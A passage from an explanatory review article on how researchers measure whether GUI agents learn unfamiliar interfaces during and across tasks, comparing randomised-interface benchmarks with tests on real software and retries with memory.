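# Can randomised interfaces measure how GUI agents learn within and across tasks?

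## Learning an interface and already knowing it

A GUI agent is an AI system that operates software by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard, much as a person does. GUI stands for graphical user interface, which is the windows, menus and buttons of an ordinary program. These agents can fill in forms, edit spreadsheets and change settings, even in programs that cannot be controlled by other means. They are also commonly called computer-use agents, though *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reserves that name for a wider class that also includes systems working through command lines or programming interfaces.

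When a GUI agent completes a task in an unfamiliar program, it may have learned how the program behaves by using it, or it may have applied a routine from training that happened to fit. The difference matters for predicting how the agent will cope with a redesign or a program that has no tutorial. Some researchers try to separate the two explanations by randomising the interface so that routines from training no longer fit. Whether that works depends on what an agent can learn and where it stores what it learns.

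### How an agent works, and where it keeps what it learns

The agent runs in a loop. The software around the model sends it a screenshot, or a text version of the screen that lists the buttons and fields. The model chooses an action, such as clicking at particular coordinates, dragging or typing. The program on screen responds, and the loop repeats with the updated screen. An *episode* is one attempt at one task. It starts from a reset state and ends when the agent succeeds, fails or reaches the action limit.

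Suppose an agent is told to export a floor plan as a PDF in a drawing program it has never used. Most programs put this command in the File menu, but this one puts it behind a Share icon in the corner of the window. Nothing on the first screen shows that the command is there.

Hu and colleagues model the loop as a partially observable decision process, meaning that the agent never sees the whole state of the machine. At step $t$ it receives an observation $o_t$, typically a screenshot, and takes an action $a_t$. One screenshot leaves a lot out, so the agent acts on the history so far,

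$$H_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, \dots, o_t),$$

and its policy, $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid H_t)$, is the rule that turns this history into the next action. Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Many agents also draw on some store outside the model. If $M$ stands for that store, the policy becomes $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid H_t, M)$, and anything the agent has learned has to sit in $\theta$, in $H_t$ or in $M$.

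The weights normally stay fixed while the agent works. Developers train them beforehand, either on demonstrations or by letting the model practise and rewarding success (reinforcement learning). In practice runs, the agent usually earns 1 for completing the task and 0 for every step before that. Hu and colleagues put the length of these runs at 50 to 200 steps. The agent earns the same reward whether it already knew about the Share icon or found it by looking. If the training data included the drawing program or a close relative of it, the program isn't really new to the agent, even if the agent is described as having "never used" it.

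The history $H_t$ and the instructions make up the model's context, which is the text and images it can consult when choosing an action. If the agent opens the File menu and finds no export command, the screenshot of that menu is then in the context and can affect its next click. By default, the context is discarded when the episode ends.

The third place is the harness, the software around the model that supplies its tools, prompts and memory. A simple example is Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, where the model can keep notes when its context fills up and can search the earlier material, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for that model. *Evolving Agent Interfaces* (Agashe, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more ambitious system, Agent S4, in which one agent studies the records of other agents working on practice tasks, then builds better tools for them and writes notes on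 when to use each. For example, an agent that used to fill in a spreadsheet cell by cell might get a tool that lets it do the job in one line of code. A selection process keeps the collections of tools that do best on tasks the builder never saw.

With such a collection, the open model Qwen3.8-27B completed 25.9% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of long desktop jobs. This was 4.7 times its score with fixed tools. The same collection raised the score of a different model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 2.2 points on held-out tasks. That gain is much smaller, but it can't be explained by a change in Luna's weights. The learning took place on practice tasks before the test. A reader who saw only the 25.9% could easily attribute it to the model itself or to its reasoning during the test.

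A score reflects both the model and its harness, and the harness can change it substantially even without any stored lessons. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments, with OpenAI's own harness and 62.7% with a neutral one. OpenAI says the difference was two changed settings that do not specifically target the benchmark. The extra 37 points may therefore have come from the model making better use of what it had seen, rather than from knowledge built into the harness.

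### Two routes to the same PDF

A *memorised procedure* is a way of doing a task that the model acquired in training and can carry out without learning anything from the current interface. *Within-task adaptation* is a change in an agent's behaviour during an episode caused by what it observed in that episode. In the drawing program, an agent with the right memorised procedure clicks the Share icon, picks PDF and stops. An adapting agent opens the File menu, sees no export command, closes the menu and tries the Share icon in the corner. Both produce the same PDF, so a grader that checks for the PDF passes both.

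Averaging over many tasks does not show whether an agent learned an interface or already knew it. Suppose a tester tries two agents on 100 programs. The first has a memorised export procedure for 60 of them and fails on the rest. The second has no memorised procedures but finds the command in 60 programs within its limit of actions. Both score 60%. If every program then moves its export command in an update, the first agent's score falls towards zero while the second's stays about the same. The tester could not have predicted this difference from the original scores. Real agents combine stored knowledge with search. Even a sensible search of the drawing program relies on stored expectations about where export commands usually are, so a tester can hope to measure only how much each source contributed.

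The number of actions an agent takes is not a reliable measure of whether it already knew the interface, even though an agent that knows the way should need fewer. A run may be short only because the right button was in plain view with a clear label, and an agent that knew the procedure may still have a long run because it kept clicking a few pixels off target. Adaptation is defined as a change with a particular cause, so to establish that the empty File menu changed what the agent did next, a tester needs to know what the agent would have done had the menu looked different. A single run doesn't provide that comparison.

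The agent's second task in the same program is to export another floor plan, this time as an image. *Cross-task learning* is better performance on a later task because of something retained from earlier ones. When the agent produces and keeps the change, for example by writing "export is under Share" in its notes, researchers call it self-improvement. If the agent goes straight to the Share icon this time, the note may be the reason, but the agent may also have known the way before the first task, or the second task may be easier. If the tester cleared the context and notes between the two tasks and left the weights unchanged, nothing from the first task could have survived to explain the direct route. An ordinary success rate does not record what the agent had available when it acted.

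### What stored knowledge is worth

This matters mainly if stored knowledge contributes substantially to success. The most direct evidence that it does comes from *GUI Knowledge Bench* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a set of 3,483 multiple-choice and yes/no questions about 292 applications on six platforms. Some questions are about the interface (what a button is for, whether a switch is on), some are about interaction (what a given click or drag will do), and the rest are about procedure (which order of steps completes a task). Red boxes and dots mark the relevant parts of each screenshot, so that a model does not lose points for failing to locate a button.

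The tested models date from 2025, so their absolute scores are out of date, but the differences between tasks are more interesting. OpenAI's o3, the best of them, scored 73.3% overall, but 95.5% on putting the steps of a task in order and 74.8% on predicting which screen would follow an action. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 91.6% and 49.8% on the same two tasks. These models were far better at recognising the usual way to do a job than at predicting how an interface would respond. The ordering scores may be too high, because a chatbot drafted the step sequences before human annotators checked them, and models may find another model's plans easy to put in order.

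Shi and colleagues then tested whether such knowledge helps an agent complete tasks. They added a written plan to each task description given to UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model trained for GUI tasks. Its success rate rose from 24.8% to 27.6% with plans by GPT-4o, to 28.2% with plans by people, and to 30.8% with plans by o3. GPT-4o and o3 wrote their plans from the task instructions, so the six-point gain from o3's plans is a nearly pure measure of how much a memorised procedure helps an agent that lacks it. The gain is modest, and more than two thirds of attempts still failed.

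In one task, the agent had to open the notes pane through the View button before it could add a note to a document. It kept inserting comments and text boxes instead and failed all 32 attempts, but it succeeded when given the missing information. Without that information, it did not adapt within the task, even though the screen kept showing that its approach was wrong.

In a further experiment, Shi and colleagues turned 39 of the questions into small tasks and gave them to five models. Models always failed the task when they had answered the question wrongly, and succeeded between 0% and 20% of the time, depending on the model, when they had answered correctly. Shi and colleagues conclude that GUI knowledge is "necessary but not sufficient" for success, and attribute many of the remaining failures to imprecise clicking. "Necessary" is too strong for this evidence. Two of the five models,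 Gemini 2.5 Pro and Doubao-V-Pro, failed every task whether or not they had answered correctly, so their results cannot show whether success depends on knowing the answer. The example task that Shi and colleagues give also needs only one click, on a switch that restricts search results to Japan. This leaves an agent almost no room to learn during the task, so the example cannot show whether learning could have made up for the missing knowledge.

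### Where the ordinary scores stand

OSWorld is the benchmark that developers quote most for GUI agents. Its current version, OSWorld-Verified, has 369 tasks on a live Ubuntu desktop, and gentic.news gives the human score as 72.4%. The best agents passed that score some time ago. In June 2026, R&D World (2026) collected the developers' own figures, which were 83.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, 85.0% for Claude Fable 5 and 85.4% for Claude Mythos Preview.

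OSWorld 2.0 is a separate and much harder test. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours each, and agents need roughly 318 tool calls per task, compared with about 30 in the original OSWorld. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, each task has about 27 weighted checkpoints. The binary score counts only tasks where the agent passes every checkpoint, while the partial score gives credit for the fraction passed. Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 83.4% on the original, fully completed 20.6% of these tasks.

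Scores have climbed since then. These are among the results that Steel has gathered on its public leaderboard:

| Model | Binary score | Partial score | Who ran it, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | Benchmark's authors, official harness |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | Meta, in its own harness |
| GPT-6 Astra | not listed | 72.6% | OpenAI, on the tasks that need no internet |
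| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic, with modified tasks and grading |

The results can't be strictly ranked because of the differences shown in the last column, but full completion has clearly risen well above 21%. Steel lists no OSWorld 2.0 result for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Snorkel AI reports nearly equal scores for the two, 47.5% and 46.9% respectively, on Agents' Last Exam V1.1, a different test of long professional computer work.

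Scores on OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0 cannot show how much the agents learned during the test. The original OSWorld covers nine applications, including LibreOffice Writer, which has had public manuals and tutorials for many years. An agent that had memorised many procedures would do well there, and so would a fast learner. The low scores on OSWorld 2.0 do not show that agents fail to learn, either. Its tasks also require an agent to combine several sources, infer facts that no screen shows and react to events that occur midway, so an agent can master the interface and still fail the task.

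An agent must use what appears on the screen to get through 300 actions, so in that sense every success on OSWorld 2.0 involves some adaptation. But most of what the agent has to find out may be content, such as whose visa form this is or which receipt belongs to which claim. Learning how the form itself works is different, and a checkpoint on the finished form does not measure it separately.

There are three approaches to measuring how much of an agent's success came from learning the interface in front of it. The first is to randomise the interface, changing what controls do or where navigation leads from one episode to the next, so that the agent has to find out how it works each time. The second is to use real software, on the grounds that people will use agents there and that success on an artificial interface may depend on skills nobody needs. The third can use either kind of interface,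 and compares each run with a control run that has the same retries and computation but in which the tester has removed or replaced the supposed source of learning, such as the agent's notes.

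## The case for randomising what an interface does

An agent that goes straight to the Share icon in the drawing program may have seen that program in training. But training cannot supply the export command's location if a tester chooses it at random just before each episode. If nothing on the first screen reveals the location either, an agent that finds the command more often than guessing would allow must have got information about where it was from the interface during the episode.

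The argument is attractive because it requires no knowledge of the training data. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same difficulty with agents that improve on familiar tasks by using 20 text games with made-up rules, some of them deliberately perverse. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. Made-up rules work as long as no model has trained on them, but once people discuss the games online, later models may be trained on those discussions. Choosing the rules at random at test time avoids this problem, even if all the possible rules are public.

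Whatever the tester draws is a *hidden property*, $z$: a fact about how the interface responds that the starting screen does not show and that can differ between episodes. Let $p(a)$ be the probability, over all draws, that action $a$ is the right one, and let $\pi(a)$ be how often the agent picks it. An agent that commits itself without finding out anything about $z$ succeeds with probability

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,p(a) \;\le\; \max_a p(a).$$

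If the export command is equally likely to be in any of ten places, an agent that learns nothing can expect to score at most 10%. Twenty successes in 100 episodes would then be strong evidence of learning, since luck alone would produce at least that many in only about one in 500 tests. The ceiling is higher when some places are more likely than others. If the tester left the command behind the Share icon in half of the episodes, an agent that always clicked Share would score 50% without learning anything. "Chance" here therefore means the score of the best fixed guess, which can be much higher than the score of random clicking.

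### What the hidden property has to satisfy

Lu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn from Move*, turn the argument into conditions that a tester can check. Let $D(z)$ be everything the agent has to go on before it acts when the hidden value is $z$: the instruction, the earlier screens and actions, and the current screen. A *probe*, $b$, is an action taken to find out how the interface responds. Write $P(\cdot \mid D, b, z)$ for the distribution of the next screen after the probe, and $a^*(D, z)$ for the right thing to do after that. The property qualifies if it has two different possible values, $z$ and $z'$, for which

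$$D(z) = D(z') = D, \qquad P(\cdot \mid D, b, z) \neq P(\cdot \mid D, b, z'), \qquad a^*(D, z) \neq a^*(D, z').$$

In words, the agent has seen exactly the same things under both values of the hidden property, the same probe leads to different screens, and the right action afterwards differs. If the starting views differed, the agent could read the value off the screen. If the probe had the same result under both values, the agent would learn nothing from it and could succeed only by luck. If one later action worked under both, the agent could ignore the hidden property and carry out a stored procedure. Lu and colleagues also require the value to stay fixed within an episode.

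Lu and colleagues let the agent know in advance the conventions of graphical interfaces, the rules of the application and even the family of rules from which the tester draws. They withhold only the value for the current episode. An agent may well have learned in training to look at every button before clicking one, but it still cannot finish the task without taking in what the buttons show.

The requirement that the right action should differ is easy to break by accident. Suppose the drawing program has ten icons, wrong clicks do no harm, and the episode ends as soon as the PDF appears. An agent that clicks all ten icons in order then succeeds on every draw without using anything it sees. The tester has to separate looking from committing to an answer, for example by counting only the first click, or else work out how often clicking the icons in order would succeed within the action limit.

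Success under these conditions shows that the agent got information during the episode, but failure is harder to interpret. In *Witness* (2026), a set of grid puzzles with hidden rules, telling Claude Opus 5 the rules raised its score from 59.9 to 97.8. The score compares the number of actions an agent needs with the number people need. Telling the rules to an open model with 27 billion parameters raised its score by only 2.1 points. Opus 5's main problem was not knowing the rules, whereas the smaller model could not play well even when it knew them. A low score on a randomised interface could have either cause, and the tester cannot tell which without also running a version that discloses the hidden value.

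### What a tester can randomise

Researchers have varied many things about GUI tasks, from the state of a menu to the effect of a mouse movement. Most of these changes don't meet the conditions above, but they can still be useful for measuring other things.

The mildest change is to a task's parameters, such as a file name, or to its starting state. *WorldGUI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) took 111 tasks in common desktop and web applications and made 500 altered versions by running short scripts before the agent started. Some scripts completed part of the task, some left the program in an unrelated place, and some made a small change such as opening the wrong tab. An agent that follows a fixed plan can then fail at its first step. For example, if the script has already opened a dropdown menu, the agent's planned click closes it.

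The best agent, which Zhao and colleagues built on GPT-5.1, completed 45.8% of all the tasks, against 85.3% for human experts. By category, the agent's scores work out to 68% on the original tasks and 41% on the altered ones, compared with 92% and 84% for people. Part of the agent's drop reflects extra work, since it did worst (34.1%) where it had to add steps. But it also completed only 52.1% of the tasks where the script had already done some of the work, which is below its score on the full-length originals, though the mix of applications may differ. The agent seems to have often kept to a plan that no longer fitted the screen. However, the open menu was visible on the screen, so an agent that looked carefully had no need to experiment.

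Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) vary appearance and layout in *GUI-Perturbed*, arguing that a fixed screenshot cannot distinguish a model that understands a page from one that has memorised where things usually are. They took 390 steps from archived web pages and rendered each page in four ways: unchanged, with shuffled buttons and new styling, at 70% zoom, and with smaller text. Each version came with two instructions, one that named the target ("click the Submit button") and one that located it by a neighbour ("click the button above Email"). They tested three 7-billion-parameter models that share a base (Qwen2.5-VL, UI-TARS-1.5 and GTA1) on the resulting 3,120 items. For each item, the model saw one screenshot and gave one click.

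The wording of the instruction mattered far more than the appearance of the page. On unaltered pages, accuracy fell by 27 percentage points for GTA1, 42 for Qwen2.5-VL and 56 for UI-TARS-1.5 when the instruction located the target by a neighbouring element. Zooming out lowered accuracy by 3 to 8 points, a statistically significant loss in 9 of 12 comparisons. Restyling produced a significant loss in 1 of 12, and smaller text in none. Restyling changed the outcome of 14.9% of predictions, nearly as many as zooming did (15.5%), but its effects nearly cancelled out, with 378 predictions getting worse and 320 getting better. With zooming, 485 got worse and 241 got better.

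Wang and colleagues conclude that the models store absolute positions, and they saw models click where the target would have been at full size. This is good evidence that stored positions caused those clicks, but they may not explain the whole drop. At 70% zoom a button has about half its original area, so a slightly inaccurate click is more likely to miss. They also fine-tuned UI-TARS-1.5 on about 25,000 examples, most of them altered pages, adjusting only a tiny share of its weights. Its score on zoomed pages with named targets fell from 85.3% to 77.2%, so this amount of training on varied pages did not make the model robust to changes in appearance.

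GUI-Perturbed measures robustness, which is whether a model can still use what it already knows when an interface looks different. It does not require the model to learn about the interface. The screenshot shows the altered layout, and a model that gets one click has no chance to probe.

Interruptions and noise look more like a test of adaptation, because they arise while the agent is working. *RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 207 tasks, 172 on the web and 35 on Android phones, and 42 kinds of disturbance, including overlays, delays, incoming calls and fake search bars. Each task comes as a *matched pair*, two versions with the same goal and content that differ in one chosen respect, here the presence of noise. Seven agents each had three attempts of up to ten steps at each version, and passed if any attempt succeeded.

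Every agent did worse with noise. The relative drop ranged from 13.8% for OpenManus, a web agent, to 78.6% for AppAgent, a phone agent, although the larger figure rests on few tasks: AppAgent went from 14 of the 35 phone tasks to 3. Self-Operating Computer, the agent with the highest scores, fell from 85.6% to 71.4%. The kind of disturbance made a clear difference:

| Kind of disturbance | What it affects | Relative drop in tasks passed |
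|---|---|---|
| Temporal | When information or screen states become available | 35.3% |
| Logical | What the content seems to mean | 26.7% |
| Behavioural | How the interface responds to actions | 23.1% |
| Visual | What the agent sees | 16.0% |

The agents also acted differently in the noisy runs. Even when both runs succeeded, the number of edits needed to turn the clean run into the noisy one averaged 81% of the clean run's length. Some of this difference is presumably within-task adaptation, where the agent responds to what it saw, but some may be the ordinary variation between two clean runs of the same agent.

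The behavioural disturbances come closest to a hidden property, since a control may do something that the agent could not have foreseen. But Wu and colleagues define robustness as maintaining performance under disturbance, and they leave the instruction and the success criterion unchanged, so an agent passes if it closes the pop-up and returns to its memorised procedure. *Benchmarking and Improving GUI Agents in High-Dynamic Environments* (2026) makes a related criticism of two earlier collections of anomalies, GUI-Robust and D-GARA, in which the state of the task stays fully observable at each step. The benchmark it proposes includes states that occur between one screenshot and the next, so the agent can miss them. These are hidden events, which the agent could not discover by knowing how the controls work.

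A memorised procedure stops working when the tester changes what the agent's actions do. The simplest such change is to shuffle the functions of the controls, so that identical-looking buttons do different things in different episodes. The agent can then learn what a button does by observing its effect once.

*Control laws* demand more. A control law is the rule linking an input, such as a mouse movement, to its effect on the screen, and its *gain* is the number that says how much effect a unit of input has, and in which direction. Suppose an image turns by

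$$\Delta\theta = k\,\Delta x$$

degrees clockwise when the mouse moves $\Delta x$ pixels to the right, and the tester draws the gain $k$ afresh each time. The agent moves 40 pixels to the right and the image turns 20 degrees anticlockwise, so $k = -0.5$. If the image still has to turn 60 degrees clockwise, the agent must move 120 pixels to the left. The screen after the first move does not show $k$. The agent can work it out only by comparing the change on the screen with its own action. Lu and colleagues treat this as a separate and higher level of difficulty, and their benchmark, LatentGUIWorld, has tasks with hidden functions and tasks with hidden gains.

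Both ways of randomising have precedents in robotics. Roboticists who trained controllers in simulation randomised lighting and textures so that the controllers would learn to ignore them. GUI-Perturbed borrows this idea. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) randomised the physics instead in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*. They trained a simulated arm to push a puck while varying 95 parameters, including masses, friction and the gains of the arm's controller. A controller cannot ignore friction and has to infer it from the results of its recent actions, so Peng and colleagues gave theirs an internal memory. In a desktop interface, shuffled buttons and random gains are the counterpart of random friction.

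A tester can also randomise the *navigation graph*, the map of which control on which screen leads to which other screen. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) describes a simulator, built mainly for training agents, that generates such graphs and uses rare icons with random names so that a model cannot guess where an icon leads. To reach a screen several levels down, an agent has to find the right control on each screen along the way. If the first screen has five exits, each screen on the first level below it has three and each screen on the second level has two, only one of 30 routes leads to a given screen on the third level, and an agent that takes a wrong turn also has to go back.

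### Ten buttons, ten functions

In a hypothetical test, an agent sees a toolbar with ten identical, unlabelled buttons and must click the one that exports a PDF. Each button is randomly assigned one of ten functions. Resting the pointer on a button shows its function and counts as a probe. The first click counts as the agent's answer. One of the tasks in LatentGUIWorld is similar, but uses hidden messages instead of functions.

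An agent that clicks without looking succeeds 10% of the time, however many toolbars it saw in training. An agent that looks at one button after another, never repeats itself and clicks when it sees the export function always succeeds. It needs anywhere from one to ten probes, all equally likely, so the average is

$$\frac{1 + 2 + \dots + 10}{10} = 5.5.$$

An agent that forgets where it has looked and picks a button at random each time also finds the right one eventually, but it needs ten probes on average. The success rate therefore shows whether the agent looked before it clicked, and the number of probes shows whether it remembered where it had looked. The tester can also calculate how many actions an agent with no prior knowledge of the interface would need, which isn't possible with ordinary software.

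Next, the agent has to print the floor plan, which needs a different function on the same toolbar. Suppose the search for the export button took $k$ probes. An agent with perfect memory now knows what $k$ buttons do, and $k-1$ of them are among the nine that could be the print button. With probability $(k-1)/9$ it already knows where to click and needs no new probe. Otherwise the print function is behind one of the $10-k$ buttons it has not examined, and finding it takes $(11-k)/2$ probes on average. Averaged over all values of $k$, the expected number of new probes is

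$$\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10} \frac{10-k}{9}\cdot\frac{11-k}{2} = \frac{330}{180} \approx 1.83.$$

An agent that remembers nothing from the first task needs 5.5 probes again, about 3.7 more than an agent that remembers everything. A real agent should fall somewhere between the two.

If the tester reshuffles the functions before the second task, the saving disappears and both agents need 5.5 probes. An agent with outdated notes loses nothing if it looks at the print function's old button first and drops the notes when they turn out to be wrong, because that button is as good a place to start as any other. But an agent that trusts its notes and clicks there without looking is back to a 10% success rate.

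### How often to redraw

A *resampling schedule* is the rule for when the tester redraws the hidden properties, whether every episode, every block of tasks, or partway through an episode. What an agent has learned about these properties is useful only until the next draw, so the schedule determines which of the agent's stores (its context, its outside memory or its weights) can hold useful knowledge of them.

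At one extreme, a value can change at every step. Peng and colleagues held most of their parameters fixed for a whole episode, but they redrew the sensor noise and the delay between actions each time the arm acted. A controller can learn to cope with this kind of noise in general, but it cannot learn the current value because that value is redrawn at the next action.

Changing the interface partway through an episode tests whether an agent notices that its knowledge is out of date. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) describes the pattern that would indicate learning. The researchers ran their controller in simulation and disturbed the physics after the 10th and 30th successful moves of the cube. A controller that learns during the trial should get faster at first, slow down abruptly after the change, and then speed up again. A controller that is robust but doesn't learn during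 the trial might also slow down after the change, but it would not be expected to recover gradually.

*AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai et al., 2026) applies this schedule to language models in text-based tasks. A model chooses among four actions in a series of cases, such as decisions in finance or healthcare, and a hidden rule decides which action is best. The model may invent test cases and see the outcome of each action. Partway through, without notice, a new factor replaces one of those in the rule, and the effect of another is reversed. On a scale where random choice gets 0 and perfect choice 100, the best of eight models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 67.25. Without the change, scores were 6.2 points higher on average and 14.7 higher for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The weakest models gained less than one point, because they had hardly learned the original rule. A small drop after a change can therefore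 mean that an agent adapted well or that it never learned anything, and only its score before the change tells the two apart.

Redrawing at the start of every episode isolates within-task adaptation. On the toolbar, an agent with years of notes still needs 5.5 probes on average, and any success rate above 10% has to come from what it learns in the current episode. This holds only if the draw is new to the agent. LatentGUIWorld uses a fixed set of test cases, and resetting a case restores its hidden value. For a single attempt at an unseen case, this works as well as a fresh draw. But an agent that kept notes and tried the same case twice could answer from memory the second time, as could a model whose training data included a leaked copy of the test cases.

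When the mapping stays fixed over a block of tasks, the test measures memory for facts, which can reduce the number of probes from 5.5 to 1.83. *Alchemy* (Wang, King and colleagues, 2021) is a video game built on this schedule. The player uses potions to turn stones into more valuable ones, and a hidden "chemistry" determines what each potion does. The chemistry stays the same for ten trials, with new stones and potions each time, and then the game draws another from 167,424 possibilities. A player that knew the chemistry from the start scored 288.5 per block. An ideal learner, which started without that knowledge but drew the right conclusions from everything it saw, scored only 4.1 points less, at 284.4. A simple heuristic that applied potions at random until a stone reached its top value scored 145.7. The two agents that DeepMind trained scored 140.2 and 156.2. Comparing them with the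 reference scores makes it clear that the agents gained almost nothing from the chances to learn. These were reinforcement learning agents from 2021, so their results are weak evidence about current models, but similar reference scores would be useful in a GUI test. Reshuffling the toolbar at the end of a block provides a further check, because an agent that relied on remembered facts should immediately go back to 5.5 probes, while one that had only become better at using the pointer would keep its gains.

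The tester can also test transfer by redrawing the details in every episode while keeping an underlying rule fixed. Suppose the ten functions always follow one another in the same order along the toolbar, starting again from the left after the last button, and only the starting point changes. Notes such as "print is the third button" are then useless in the next episode. But an agent that has worked out the order needs only one probe, because the function of any one button reveals the other nine. In half of the games in Learn2Play Bench, characters, objects or layouts change between episodes in this way while the rule stays constant. The drawback is that a constant rule, unlike a fresh draw, can end up in training data. If an agent needs only one probe on the first toolbar it sees and on later ones, it already knew the order.

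## The case for testing on real software

People want GUI agents to work in programs such as LibreOffice and Thunderbird, and to keep working after an update rearranges them. The most direct way to test whether an agent can learn such a program is to give it that program. A stronger argument for testing on real software is that an agent on a randomised interface uses a different skill from the one it needs in ordinary use.

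### Conventions as knowledge

An agent that opens a new program usually expects to find the export command in the File menu and undo on Ctrl+Z, because most programs work that way. Designers follow these conventions so that users can apply what they know from one program to the next. Learning a new program then mostly means noticing where it departs from the conventions.

A uniform random draw gives no credit for good expectations. Suppose the export command can be in ten places. Across real programs it is in the File menu 70% of the time, behind a Share icon 10% of the time, and in each of the other eight places 2.5% of the time. An agent that knows these odds and tries the likeliest places first needs, on average,

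$$0.7\cdot 1 + 0.1\cdot 2 + 0.025\,(3+4+\dots+10) = 2.2$$

looks to find it, against 5.5 for an agent that searches in random order. If a tester makes all ten places equally likely, both agents need 5.5. The test then rates them as equal, although one of them finds the command more than twice as fast in the programs that people use.

The problem gets worse when a familiar control does something arbitrary. If the Save icon closes the document, an agent can do well only by dropping a habit that is right almost everywhere else. But a misclick or a slow program can also produce a surprising screen, so an agent with good reason to trust Save icons should need more than one surprise before it stops. A low score might then reflect well-founded caution rather than an inability to learn. This objection applies to a mouse that turns an image the wrong way, but not to the toolbar of ten unlabelled buttons,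 which gives the agent no habit to suppress.

Some direct evidence suggests that current agents rely on convention. In *Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built UI-Verse, a set of paired interfaces to a simple word processor. The word processor's 63 functions, such as bold text and page setup, are the same in every version, and only the design differs. The baseline designs follow Jakob Nielsen's ten usability guidelines, a standard checklist for software that people use. The revised designs add guidelines meant for agents. One is that a control should keep its place, look and effect in similar situations and should not depend on a physical metaphor that the agent rarely saw in training.

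With that one guideline added, the success rate of Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 26% to 38%, and that of OpenCUA-7B from 13% to 23%. Agent-S3, a harness in which GPT-5.4-Mini plans and a smaller model finds the targets on screen, went from 18% to 45%. The share of runs that failed through faulty reasoning fell for all three. The models did not change, so the difference must come from the interface (or from chance, since Agent-S3's results varied a lot between runs). Liu and colleagues argue that consistent controls let an agent reuse what it has learned instead of having to keep rediscovering what each control does.

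It is not clear how much of the gain comes from consistency as such.

In the paper's illustrated example, the baseline requires the agent to drag an image to rotate or move it, and the revised design offers buttons for both. Clicking a button is easier than dragging precisely, whatever the agent expects. The tasks also depend, by design, on the parts of the interface that changed.

These results still offer considerable support for testing on real software. If a change of layout alone can more than double an agent's success rate, an interface that breaks conventions at random will lower scores for reasons that have little to do with learning. A supporter of randomisation can answer that an agent that succeeds with familiar controls but fails with unfamiliar ones did not learn the unfamiliar ones within its 30 steps, and that the test should expose this weakness. Both readings fit the data.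 A tester can also shuffle an interface and then keep it stable for the whole episode, which breaks convention but preserves consistency, part of what helped the agents in UI-Verse.

### Repeated attempts at the same task

Tests on real software still need a way to tell learning from prior knowledge. One option is to give the agent several attempts at the same task from the same starting state. An agent that already knew the procedure should usually succeed at once, so success only on a later attempt might be a sign of learning.

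*MemGUI-Bench* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used this design with 128 tasks in 26 Android apps, including Amazon, Wikipedia and the note-taking app Joplin. The test system restores the phone to a saved state before each attempt and allows up to three attempts per task. Two of the 11 agents, Agent-S2 and Mobile-Agent-E, store lessons from successes and failures in long-term memory that survives the reset. The other nine start each attempt without such notes.

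The table below shows results for five of the agents. The first score counts tasks the agent completed on its first attempt, and the second counts tasks it completed on at least one of its three attempts. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Agent | Long-term memory | First attempt | Within three attempts | Share of first failures it later solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-S2 | Yes | 27.3% | 49.2% | 30% |
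| Mobile-Agent-E | Yes | 5.5% | 10.2% | 5% |
| M3A | No | 32.8% | 47.7% | 22% |
| T3A | No | 22.7% | 42.2% | 25% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | No | 6.2% | 10.2% | 4% |

Agent-S2 gained 21.9 points and GUI-Owl-7B gained about 4. This difference reflects the strength of the two agents more than the effect of memory, because T3A gained 19.5 points without long-term memory. T3A runs on the same model as Agent-S2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, while GUI-Owl-7B is a much smaller model.

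Luck could even account for the whole of Agent-S2's gain. Models choose their actions with some randomness, so an agent can fail once and succeed the next time without having learned anything. If Agent-S2 had the same 27.3% chance on every task and every attempt, it would complete

$$1-(1-0.273)^3 \approx 61.6\%$$

of the tasks within three attempts, more than the 49.2% it managed. Real tasks differ in difficulty, which lowers this figure, so the calculation does not show that memory was useless. It does show that the rise from 27.3% to 49.2% is no evidence of learning without a control run that has the same retries and no memory.

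Liu and colleagues conclude more firmly that dedicated long-term memory is essential for learning efficiently across attempts. They cite a "failure recovery rate", which gives full credit for success on the second attempt and half credit on the third. They report a rate of 21.5% for Agent-S2 and 0.8% to 4.4% for the agents without long-term memory, but that range leaves out T3A and M3A, whose rates in the same results are 20.7% and 16.3%.

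The better evidence comes from removing Agent-S2's long-term memory on a sample of 40 tasks. This lowered its score within three attempts from 45.0% to 25.0%, and its first-attempt score from 27.5% to 17.5%. Retries therefore let the agent complete seven more tasks with memory and three more without it. This suggests a real benefit, but a difference of four tasks is small. The drop on first attempts may also be chance, or notes from one task may have helped with the next, since the benchmark consists of 64 pairs of similar tasks.

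Even if memory clearly improved an agent's results, that would not show that the agent had learned an interface. In 115 of the 128 tasks, the agent has to carry information from one screen to another, such as the prices of several products. A note that helps on the second attempt could hold a price, a better order of steps or the location of a button. M3A's first-attempt score also rose from 32.8% to 51.6% when it kept the whole conversation in its context. On tasks like these, much of that gain presumably came from remembering content within the episode.

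Grading also adds some noise. A language model judged the runs, and when its grades were compared with those of human graders on 256 runs, 82.5% of the runs it passed were true successes. Each extra attempt gives an agent another chance to be passed by mistake.

### When the software changes

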